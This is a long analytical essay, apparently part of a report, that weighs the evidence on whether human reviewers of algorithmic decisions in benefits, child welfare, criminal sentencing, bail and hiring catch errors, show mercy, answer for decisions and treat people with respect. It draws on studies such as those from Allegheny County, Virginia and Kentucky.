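People mainly preferred an answer from the officials who handled the claim, not from just any human. Developers did slightly better than the AI system on trust, but not significantly better on perceived fairness. People also preferred that citizens, rather than experts, be able to ask. This preference was more than half as strong as the preference for officials over developers, although the researchers suggest that it may reflect a distrust of experts particular to China.

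These results give only limited support to the belief that a decision is answerable because it has a named official. The experiment compared groups of people and never named an official. Staff confirmed the amount in every version, and someone always had to answer for it, so the results can't show what people would think of a decision without a reviewer or without accountability. A signature on Marta's letter would tell her who signed it without giving anyone the right to question that person.

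Many people may also overlook such arrangements. Of the 1,672 participants, 578 failed an attention check that asked who had to answer to whom, and the researchers excluded them. Claimants who skim a letter from the benefit office may pay no more attention.

The effects were small, perhaps because nothing had gone wrong and participants were about to receive money. *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* reports three survey experiments with 1,135 people in China, in which accountability mattered most when an AI decision caused people a loss. A refusal like Marta's might therefore make people care more about who is accountable for it.

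People may still hold an official less responsible if she works with an algorithm. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,098 Chinese citizens assigned less blame for an error when AI had made the decision or helped to make it. Having an official check the system would give Marta someone to question, but other people might be more willing to excuse that official's mistakes.

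## Whether reviewers catch errors and weigh exceptions

People who rate a procedure in an experiment never see the reviewer at work. The American participants who expected an official and an algorithm to be more accurate together than either alone were guessing, as Marta would be if she asked for an official to look at her claim. Researchers can test this guess by comparing reviewers' decisions with the algorithm's, if they can tell which decision was right.

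### What a useful override requires

To correct an error, a reviewer has to notice it, and for that she usually needs something to compare the output with, such as the claimant's letter, the original documents or her own knowledge of similar cases. She also needs enough time to look and the authority to change the result. Judging a case on its individual circumstances requires all of this too, and depends even more on information, because an official can't take account of back pay that isn't in her file.

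A reviewer in this position can still make things worse, because she will sometimes override correct outputs. Suppose a benefit office's system decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong.

| Invented numbers | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 100 |
| Careful reviewer | 40 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 78 |
| Hasty reviewer | 40 of 100 | 54 of 900 | 114 |
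| Careful reviewer, better software | 8 of 20 | 20 of 980 | 32 |

The hasty reviewer overrides 40 per cent of the wrong outputs and only 6 per cent of the right ones, which is better than chance. But there are nine times as many right outputs, so 54 of her 94 overrides are mistakes, and the office ends up with 14 more errors than if it had accepted every output. For a yes-or-no decision, a reviewer reduces errors only if more than half of her overrides are correct.

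In the last row, the office has bought software that gets only 20 claims wrong. The careful reviewer still overrides 40 per cent of wrong outputs and 2 per cent of right ones, but she now adds 12 errors on balance. She used to remove more errors than she added, and the only change is that the software makes fewer mistakes for her to find.

These totals give all errors equal weight. An office that considers a wrongful refusal much worse than a wrongful grant might reasonably keep the hasty reviewer if most of her mistakes are wrongful grants.

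### Child welfare calls in Allegheny County

The best evidence that reviewers can resist a wrong output comes from a fault in a real system. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide whether to investigate reports of possible neglect or abuse. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that uses public records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child having to leave home was high enough, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate.

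The fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros where the records held something else, so staff sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out the correct scores and compared both the correct and the displayed scores with staff's decisions. Their analysis covers 11,802 reports and excludes cases that the law required staff to investigate.

Staff investigated 66 per cent of all reports with the mandatory label, compared with 57 per cent of those given it by mistake. The 66 per cent includes the mistaken labels, so the gap between correct and mistaken ones was somewhat wider than nine points. Staff adjusted far more when scores were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. They were about equally likely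 to investigate reports that should have had the mandatory label whatever the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

The investigations suggest that staff were choosing the right cases. When staff investigated a report in the 11–15 band, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, but for only 15 per cent of the others. The displayed scores were similar for all these families, so they don't explain the difference.

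Staff also knew what the caller had said, which the tool did not use, and could look up the family's records, which were still correct when the tool's inputs were wrong. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped but could not test it, and they wonder whether staff who had always worked with a score would do as well.

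The staff may have corrected the tool's errors without noticing that it was malfunctioning. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which it didn't. Perhaps staff judged each report on everything they knew, and this brought their decisions closer to the correct score. That looks more like individual judgement, with error correction as a by-product. Their judgement helped in particular cases but did not repair the tool, much as the Australian tribunal could cancel individual debts without stopping Robo-debt.

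The study also judges staff by the tool's correctly calculated score, so it shows that they could resist a wrong score, but not that their overrides improved on correct ones. Like them, the hasty reviewer in the invented office overrides wrong outputs more readily than right ones, and she still adds errors.

A parent under suspicion would hope for a reviewer who notices when a score is too *high*. Staff clearly adjusted for such scores only in the highest band. Even there, more than half of the reports mistakenly labelled mandatory were still investigated. Some of those investigations may have been sensible, since risk was only one reason to investigate and staff investigated about 45 per cent of reports overall.

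### Some reviewers beat the algorithm

If reviewers are useful because they have extra information, the best reviewers should be those who use it well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm's recommendations. The researchers looked for an explanation in the case reports, which covered such things as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. The better judges may have been better at picking out what mattered in these reports. If so, the study is a clear example of individual judgement improving decisions, but 62 judges are too few to be sure.

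Lending may follow a similar pattern. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites research on lenders who override a credit model, which found that most overrides either were no better than random or favoured groups that were already better off. A few lenders could recognise applicants about whom the model had too little data, and they outperformed it on both accuracy and equity. Nobody yet knows how to identify these lenders in advance.

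A rejected borrower can't choose who reviews her application, so she can expect something closer to the average override. People who ask for a human reviewer may instead picture someone like these few lenders.

Some experts hardly respond to an algorithm's score. Lee and Alvero (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, report a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American college. Admissions officers read each application alongside a score from one of two models of similar accuracy, chosen at random. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models disagreed widely.

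This is reassuring for an applicant who happened to get the harsher model. But officers who barely use a score aren't checking it. They are making the decision themselves, with plenty of room for individual judgement, and the experiment doesn't show whether they judged well.

### Following the machine or a stereotype

Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a system's output, would undermine the beliefs that reviewers catch errors and weigh exceptions. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested for this bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, and also for *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned.

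Participants acted as members of a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher they saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score out of ten that predicted her future performance. They read that the score was 95 per cent accurate and that either an algorithm or human consultants had produced it. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide which source to believe. In the second and third experiments, the teacher with the lowest score had a Dutch surname for some participants and a Moroccan one for others.

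The table shows how often participants followed the score and dismissed the teacher who had the lowest one.

| Experiment | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2: 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 3: 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

None of the experiments found automation bias. The small differences in how citizens responded to the algorithm and to consultants could easily be due to chance, and civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than the consultants.

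The evidence for selective adherence is mixed. In the second experiment, participants of Dutch descent followed the score more often when it counted against the teacher with a Moroccan surname. The difference was in the direction Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had predicted, and it was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042) but not on an ordinary two-sided test (p = 0.083). It was no longer significant when they excluded people who had not read the task properly. The tendency was also no stronger when the score came from the algorithm than when it came from the consultants. Among civil servants, the difference was significant in the opposite direction.

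The civil servants took part in February 2021, just after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination and warier of algorithms. They also acknowledge that participants answering questions for a panel linked to the government may have wanted to appear unprejudiced.

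The scandal is stronger evidence against reviewers than the experiments are. Tax employees checked the flagged applications by hand and could ask for more information, so the process had human review where the affected families might have wanted it. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the employees' individual investigations were discriminatory.

The school board's task was also easy in that the contrary evidence was in the same table as the score and there were only three teachers to consider. An official with a long queue has to look for contrary evidence and may not know it exists. Because the teachers were invented, nobody can say whether participants were right to trust a brief written assessment over a score they had read was 95 per cent accurate. The experiments show that people are willing to override, which is necessary for correcting errors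 but doesn't guarantee it.

### Reviewing a hiring recommendation

Two recent accounts of reviewers in hiring conflict. One of them, *BiasLab* (2026), describes an experiment in which people saw recommendations from a racially biased AI and chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. Without the AI, they chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. The reviewers failed to remove the AI's bias and adopted it themselves.

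Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found the reverse for gender at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency. They analysed 58,765 jobs for which recruiters sought candidates between 2023 and 2025, and measured whether qualified women and men were equally likely to be listed. The AI's own lists were less fair than those recruiters made without it. The fairest lists came from recruiters who first looked through the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves.

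The Danish recruiters chose which jobs to consult the AI about, often based on how difficult the job seemed, so differences between the jobs may explain part of the result. It probably also helped that the system hid candidates' names, photos and gender, and that recruiters could search more than 180,000 CVs for people the AI had left out.

However, removing a characteristic such as gender from an algorithm can backfire, because it may leave a reviewer's mistaken beliefs about that characteristic uncorrected. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021), participants estimated test-takers' maths scores with the help of an average for similar test-takers. When the average combined women and men, participants estimated that women had done worse, although women had done better. When they saw separate averages for women and men, the difference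 in their estimates disappeared.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that governments should stop treating reviewers as a remedy for bad algorithms. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found three approaches to human oversight.

- *Restricting "solely" automated decisions*, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green objects that an organisation can avoid the restriction by adding someone who approves everything. He adds that when people can ask for a human only afterwards, the decision has already harmed them.
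- *Leaving the final decision to a person's discretion.* Green's reply is that people judge algorithmic outputs badly, so they often reject good advice and accept bad advice. Police officers in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.
- *Requiring "meaningful" oversight*, in which the reviewer can override the algorithm, understands it and considers all the relevant information. According to the research Green cites, explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify.

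Green concludes that these policies give a false sense of security. They make a flawed system acceptable without fixing it, and the official who operates it may be blamed for faults she had little power to prevent. If people accept an algorithm because they expect the reviewer to catch its mistakes, and she doesn't, the organisation has gained legitimacy from a false belief.

Green's evidence on individual judgement is weaker than his evidence on error correction. Several of the experiments he cites asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and laypeople may know less than a caseworker about which details matter. His examples from real courts are mostly of judges who detain people the tool would have released, or who treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Those are serious harms, but they don't show that the judges' predictions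 were less accurate. He also mentions the Allegheny staff as an exception.

Reviewers are supposed to consider what an algorithm leaves out. Green argues that if something is essential to a decision, the agency should build it into the algorithm, or stop using the algorithm if it can't. That would work for a common omission like back pay, but not for circumstances that nobody has thought of, some of which will arise in every large benefit system. Green would say that an algorithm with this limitation shouldn't be making the decision. An agency with a million claims and too few officials may reply that without the algorithm, everybody would face a long wait.

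Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he wants it to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to obtain public review and approval. He doesn't propose simply removing the reviewers. Showing that oversight works would require evidence of how often reviewers are right when they override the algorithm, which none of the 41 policies can supply by requiring a reviewer.

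### Is the combination better than the algorithm alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. In over 95 per cent of the comparisons, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much like an official under advisory control. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

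Whether adding a person improved on the automated system alone depended on whether the person or the system was better at the task.

- *AI better alone.* The combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI.
- *People better alone.* The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the people, and so beat the AI by even more.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference. The AI was equally accurate in both.

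| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Adding people lowered accuracy by four percentage points in detecting fake hotel reviews and raised it by 17 in identifying birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves over the AI. By that explanation, people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one also can't recognize the AI's mistakes.

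In both tasks, people looked at the same review or picture that the AI had classified. This fairly tests how well reviewers correct errors when they have only the system's information, like the clerk who compares names and dates of birth. It doesn't test reviewers who have more information, like the Allegheny staff, who also knew what the caller had said. The averages may therefore underestimate how well such reviewers correct errors. They may also overestimate how well reviewers do at work, where they have more cases and less time than people in an experiment.

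Better AI does not seem to have changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 newer papers, all on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, with only small checks by the researchers, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

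The average contradicts a general belief that a person's involvement makes an algorithm's decisions more accurate. As software improves at a task, reviewers who have no information of their own become less likely to improve its accuracy. But the average doesn't justify removing reviewers everywhere, because the experiments varied enormously and many had little to do with decisions about people's lives.

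### Inattention and badly designed jobs

A reviewer may miss an error through inattention, because she trusted the machine even though she had the evidence and time to check it. Or the organisation may have given her only four minutes and half the file, in which case a more attentive reviewer would have missed the error too.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, show that reviewers can miss errors when their job is badly designed, even if they have no algorithm to defer to. They audited 188 cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted default judgment to companies that buy debts, usually because the defendant had not responded. The court should have refused judgment in 4 per cent of the cases, awarded less in 10 per cent, and required corrections before granting judgment in 32 per cent.

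The court's attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements, and the files in the audit averaged 55 pages. The law students who reviewed the same files for the audit took 14 minutes on average. With so little time, the attorneys can't fairly be called inattentive, and training them to be more vigilant would achieve little. Defendants respond in only 6 per cent of the court's debt collection cases, so the attorneys rarely hear the other side, which is where an exception would most likely come up.

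Worledge and colleagues then tested an AI assistant that checks each requirement and highlights the passages it relied on. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster on the average requirement than those without it. The students had more time than the court's staff, so the trial doesn't show whether the assistant would help someone with only four minutes. But it suggests that Green's pessimism about explanations may not apply to explanations that point to a page the reviewer can check.

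*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) considers a similar arrangement for food benefits in the United States. An AI would check caseworkers' calculations before payment and direct staff to the specific problem. The study is a simulation with no real reviewers, but it allows for the possibility that reviewers may fail to confirm an error the AI has correctly flagged. The AI would have only the case file, so it could catch a mistyped figure more easily than a fact that nobody had recorded.

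Reviewers can stop paying attention in a well-designed job too. Kaya and Bogers cite Dell'Acqua's research on recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel", which found that experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was good. Perhaps a tool that is usually right gives people little reason to keep checking. That would further reduce the number of errors caught in the invented office, where better software already left the careful reviewer with fewer to find.

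The two kinds of failure also affect each other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on automated advice, so an overloaded reviewer may look complacent. To find out which problem it has, an office could add claims with known answers to the queue, include a wrong output with some of them, and give some reviewers more time or a fuller file. If those reviewers caught more of the wrong outputs, the problem was their working conditions. If they didn't, the office would have to consider whether they were paying attention, or whether people can do this task at all.

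Green reports that several official guidance documents use a cruder test, treating a decision as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. In the invented office, the hasty reviewer overrides the system 94 times and the careful one only 58 times, so judging them by how often they disagree with the system would favor the hasty reviewer, even though that reviewer adds errors.

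## Whether reviewers show mercy, answer for decisions and treat people with respect

Researchers can count a reviewer's errors when they know the right answer, but there is no such answer for mercy, accountability or respect, so each needs its own kind of evidence. There are large studies of mercy in real decisions. The evidence on accountability is thinner, and part of the dispute about respect isn't about evidence.

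### Lenient judges in Virginia

To confirm that reviewers show mercy, researchers would have to find them deciding more leniently than they would if they followed the risk score. They would also have to rule out error correction, where reviewers are lenient because they see that the score overstates someone's risk. American criminal courts are a good place to look, because many judges see a risk score but make the final decision themselves.

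*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines a risk score used in sentencing in Virginia. From July 2002, it covered people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. The score adds points for factors such as age, sex, employment and criminal record to predict whether someone will commit another serious crime. If the total was low enough, a ticked box on the case's cover sheet recommended diversion, which meant probation or, for some people facing prison, a shorter stay in jail.

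| Defendant's score | Judge diverted the defendant | Judge did not |
|---|---|---|
| Low, so diversion recommended | 44% | 56% |
| Higher, so no recommendation | 16% | 84% |

Judges were harsher than the recommendation in more than half of the cases where the score favoured the defendant, and lenient in about one in six of the cases where it didn't. Defendants with low scores would therefore have done better if the recommendation had been binding, while those with high scores had more reason to want a judge.

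Judges who diverted high-scoring defendants may have known something about their risk that the score missed. Stevenson and Doleac tested this by building their own prediction of reoffending from the court data. They found no sign that judges' departures from the score matched this prediction. The test can't rule out that judges had such knowledge, because a judge may notice things in the courtroom that nobody records.

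Judges' leniency did vary with other characteristics. Among defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23 than older ones. They were also more likely to divert women and unemployed people. Stevenson and Doleac suggest a "mercy hypothesis", that judges may think young people are less to blame and would be harmed more by prison, that women have children at home, or that poverty drove someone to crime. They describe this part of their work as exploratory.

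The best evidence that judges show mercy comes from how they treat young defendants. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more previous terms in jail or prison added only nine. Young people do reoffend more often, so a judge who spares a 20-year-old is treating his youth as a reason for leniency rather than correcting an error in the score. After Virginia introduced the score, young defendants became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

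Virginia could have achieved much of this leniency without relying on judges, by leaving age out of the score or subtracting points for youth. Marta's benefit office could likewise ignore any excess below twenty euros. But a rule can't be lenient towards someone whose situation nobody foresaw, and that kind of leniency is probably what many people mean by mercy. Researchers can't easily find it in court data, because they can only detect leniency towards groups that the records identify.

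Any mercy may also come from the prosecutor rather than the judge. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and the prosecutor and the defence have often agreed on the sentence before a judge approves it. Stevenson and Doleac acknowledge that they write "judges" for brevity and that prosecutors' discretion plays a large role.

### Mercy that depends on who you are

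Race affected leniency too. Among defendants with high scores, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white defendants whose scores and recommended sentences were similar. The difference was not significant among defendants with low scores.

Suppose judges divert from prison 17 of every 100 white defendants and 14 of every 100 Black defendants with the same high score. All 31 have received leniency that the score did not require, and all the judges may have felt real compassion. But if only race explains the gap, the judges as a group are also biased. Mercy and bias can therefore both be present in the same decisions. A judge may, for example, find it easier to feel compassion for a young man who reminds her of her son. Comparing similar defendants of different races can reveal the pattern, but it can't show which of the 17 white defendants would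 have gone to prison if they had been Black.

Leniency towards women raises the same difficulty. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a later study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and theft convictions in Virginia. Judges gave less jail time when they used the AI recommendations, but they also appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. The recommendations also narrowed the gap between men's and women's sentences, which Tulane presents as a reduction in gender bias. A mother who would otherwise have gone home to her children could call the same change a loss of mercy, and the sentencing figures would be consistent with both descriptions.

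People who hope for mercy from a reviewer are therefore relying on being the kind of person reviewers pity. That may be reasonable for a 19-year-old with a clean appearance and a supportive family in the front row, but it is less reasonable for a defendant whom judges tend to see as dangerous.

### A recommendation more lenient than the judges

In Kentucky, the legislature was more lenient than the judges. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, in which judges there decided whether people who had been arrested must post money to leave jail before trial. From June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money from defendants with low or moderate risk scores.

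The law recommended against money bail in about 90 per cent of cases, but before the law judges had released people without it in only 32 per cent. Albright estimates that the recommendation and related changes raised the rate among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants from 31 to 46 per cent. This implies that judges still required money bail in more than half of the cases in which the law advised against it. They could do so by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to a court officer on the phone.

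The leniency came from a political decision about the threshold, not from a change in the score. The legislature set the limit at which points counted as a reason for money bail at 14. According to Albright, a limit of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. Judges mostly used their discretion to be harsher, so a defendant hoping for mercy would usually have done better if nobody could override the recommendation.

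Some of the leniency was also short-lived. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that the number of people released before trial in Kentucky rose by 13 per cent when the law took effect, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by 2016. It also cites a 2019 study in which judges were more likely to disregard a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the pretrial research available when they wrote showed that racial disparities grew after courts adopted risk scores, but largely because judges in some regions followed the scores more than judges in others. A Black defendant may therefore have fared worse because of where he was arrested, even if his judge would have treated a white defendant the same way.

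### Whom judges answer to

To confirm that reviewers add accountability, we would want to see them explain their decisions to someone entitled to an explanation and face consequences roughly in proportion to the control they had.

Virginia's judges have to give written reasons when they depart from the sentencing guidelines. But the risk score only widened the range of sentences that count as following the guidelines. A judge can therefore send a low-risk defendant to prison despite a recommendation for diversion without explaining why, but must normally give written reasons for diverting a high-risk defendant. Kentucky's judges had to give an explanation of a few words, and they gave it to the court officer rather than the defendant.

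Judges do face consequences. Virginia's legislature decides every eight years whether to reappoint each judge, and since 2009 it has formally considered how often the judge follows the guidelines. But this makes judges answerable to politicians, who have different concerns from defendants. Albright points out that a judge is more likely to be blamed for releasing someone who then commits a crime than for detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble, because nobody can show that the detention was a mistake.

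In 2016 Judge Aaron Persky sentenced a Stanford student to six months in jail for sexual assault, and voters later recalled him over the sentence's leniency. Critics of the sentence would say that accountability worked as it should. But the case also gives other judges a reason to be severe, so people who want a reviewer to be both merciful and accountable may be asking for things that conflict.

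An algorithm can ease this pressure. Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders that could raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence but never lower it. Even so, the share of people convicted of rape who went to jail or prison fell by 5 percentage points, and sentences became about 24 per cent shorter. Stevenson and Doleac think judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score as a second opinion, and several judges told them this.

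Albright explains the Kentucky results in a similar way. Judges could already see defendants' risk levels before the law changed, so the recommendation gave them little new information. If they cared only about information, their decisions should have stayed the same. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 points among people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, whom judges could recognize as low-risk without a score. Albright concludes that the recommendation probably shifted some of the blame for mistakes from judges to the legislature. This is plausible, but judges may also have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because agreeing was less trouble than giving a reason for disagreeing.

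### The moral crumple zone

Many critics of human review fear that reviewers will be blamed for the failures of systems they have little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, because they shield the automated system and its makers from blame, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 report for the Council of Europe, the legal scholar Karen Yeung applied the idea to human oversight and warned that people who supervise these systems may be reluctant to intervene, have only partial control and end up as scapegoats.

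Marta's official might have to approve 300 refusals a day, seeing a name, an amount and a green button for each. If a newspaper reported that the office had wrongly evicted a family, the office could point to the official's name on the letter and say that a trained member of staff had approved it. The official would be formally accountable, but punishing her would do nothing about the software or the manager who set the target of 300.

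The judges in Virginia and Kentucky don't fit this description. Unlike the official with the green button, they have real authority and could share the blame with the lawmakers who had publicly endorsed the scores. The Chinese participants blamed an official less when AI had contributed to an error, which also suggests that an algorithm can shield the person who uses it. But they were ordinary citizens reading a story and had nothing to gain from finding a scapegoat, whereas an embarrassed employer might.

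The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a partial real-world test of the "moral crumple zone", in which people have little control over an automated decision but take most of the blame for it. The tax employees had more control than that, because they investigated the flagged families themselves, and the data protection authority found fault with those investigations too. The blame also reached the government, which resigned.

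A resignation is a serious form of accountability, but people who ask for a named official seem to have a different kind in mind. Ministers answered to parliament and the public for the system as a whole, which doesn't explain to a particular family why somebody looked at its file and still treated it as a suspect.

In the Robo-debt affair, reviewers had power over individual debts but not over the system. The government did not admit that the system was unlawful until after a class action. In both countries, the authorities answered for the wider harm because of pressure from outside the review process. Individual review may still have helped, for example by leaving records for lawyers and investigators to use. But a court, a regulator or a journalist would probably be more useful to anyone who wants a reviewer mainly so that somebody will answer for a bad system.

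### Whether people ever meet the reviewer

A reviewer can respect someone she never meets by reading the file carefully. But that person won't know it without some contact, such as a conversation or a letter that shows attention to the case. To confirm the belief that reviewers treat people with respect, researchers would have to find out how often people have any contact with the reviewer and then ask them how the reviewer treated them.

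Kentucky's bail procedure shows that a human decision can involve little contact with the person it affects. After an arrest, a court officer interviews the defendant and calculates the risk score. Within 24 hours the officer phones a judge and describes the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decides within a few minutes. The defendant therefore talks to someone who can't make the decision, and the judge relies on that person's summary. A defendant who wants control over the outcome gets a little, since the officer may pass on a good argument. One who cares about standing might appreciate a courteous interview, but could also feel that her freedom deserves more attention than a few minutes on the phone.

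The Intercept (2020) quotes a man whose risk assessment had helped to keep him in jail. "There's no hands to help, there's just hands pointing at you," he said. He felt convicted before his conviction. One man's experience can't show how common this is, but it shows that someone can feel badly treated even when a score is only part of the decision.

How respectful a decision seems also depends on its outcome. Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Medical AI and human dignity*, had people read about medical decisions made by either a human or an AI, with different outcomes for the patient. Participants saw decisions by AI as dehumanising. Who decided mattered more than the outcome to how respectful the treatment seemed only when the decision was a diagnosis, but the outcome mattered more when the decision was about sharing out scarce resources, such as ventilators.

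Marta's claim is more like the ventilator case than the diagnosis case. If the same pattern holds for benefits, she may feel more respected by a program that approves her claim than by an official who refuses it. This is only a guess, because Formosa and colleagues studied invented cases and none of their deciders was a reviewer checking an algorithm. Still, it suggests that an office surveying claimants about respect should compare people who received the same outcome, because otherwise it may mistake the effect of a favorable decision for the effect of respectful treatment.

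### Coglianese's case for separating empathy from the decision

Coglianese (2021), an American professor of administrative law, thinks that defenders of human decisions overrate the people who make them. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, he argues that bureaucracies staffed by people can already be "cold and sterile". They can also be erratic. He cites a 2011 study of the 15 most active judges in one Social Security Administration office, who decided claims for disability benefits. Some granted fewer than 10 per cent of the claims they heard, and others more than 90 per cent. A claimant in that office would have had good reason to worry about which judge she got, although the judges may have received somewhat different cases.

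Officials also spend little time with the public. Coglianese quotes a report which found that federal employees spend 2 per cent of their working time, less than an hour a week, communicating with people outside their agencies. If software took over the paperwork, immigration officers could talk to more visa applicants, for example, and grant managers could get to know the people they fund. Automation could then make government more humane, as long as officials deliberately used it for that purpose.

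American law gives agencies little incentive to listen to people. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Supreme Court gave some welfare recipients the right to an oral hearing before the state stops their benefits. But courts usually decide what procedure people are owed with the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which weighs the private interests at stake, the chance of reducing errors and the cost to the government. An accurate, cheap algorithm does well on errors and cost even if nobody listens to the claimant. Coglianese therefore proposes that courts consider a right to human empathy. He opposes a right to a human decision because it would keep all the flaws of human decisions to preserve one of their virtues.

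His proposal would let an office give each task to software or a person, whichever does it better. In Marta's case, software would decide whether she qualifies, and an official would explain the decision, listen to her and help her find another way to pay the rent. An official who could not reverse the refusal might still notice the back pay and help Marta submit the missing information.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that staff will spend the time automation saves with claimants. An agency under pressure to cut costs could instead employ fewer people, and Coglianese himself expects automation to phase out many government jobs. The figure of 2 per cent is also an average for all federal employees, many of whom were never meant to deal with the public. Researchers could test the argument by following agencies that automate their decisions to see whether staff spend more hours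 with claimants or the agencies employ fewer staff.

They would also have to ask whether claimants value sympathy from an official who has no say in the decision, or whether claimants conclude that the office hired her to calm them down.

### Susienka's case for a human decision

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka argues that people in some roles owe others a human decision even if a machine would reach the same result. She is concerned with judges, doctors and others who already have duties towards particular people. Her argument starts from *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are owed simply as human moral agents. Susienka thinks that when a judge sends someone to prison for life, this respect requires a person to bear the moral weight of the sentence, by which she means understanding its significance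 for that individual's life, endorsing it and communicating it.

In Susienka's view, an AI system can produce the correct sentence but can't take responsibility for imposing it, because it has no body, no self-awareness and no share in human vulnerability. A judge who merely reads out the system's answer hasn't taken responsibility either. She argues that the defendant has then lost something, even if every human expert would have chosen the same sentence and someone would have been punished for a mistake. Her argument differs from the usual case for accountability, which mainly concerns decisions that go wrong.

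Susienka also thinks handing over such decisions degrades the people who do it. A judge who regularly has to apply a harsh law to the person in front of her may begin to ask whether the law is right. If software applies the law for her, she may lose the habit of asking and the ability to judge. Susienka extends this to citizens, who could stop seeing themselves as responsible for what their society does.

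This makes her sceptical of the usual compromise, in which a human reviewer can override the system. Like the critics of automation bias, she expects reviewers to go along with the output most of the time. Even a reviewer who is formally responsible for a decision may feel too distant from it to take on the burden of making it. On this view, Marta's official, who presses her green button 300 times a day, would give the claimants nothing that they are owed as human beings.

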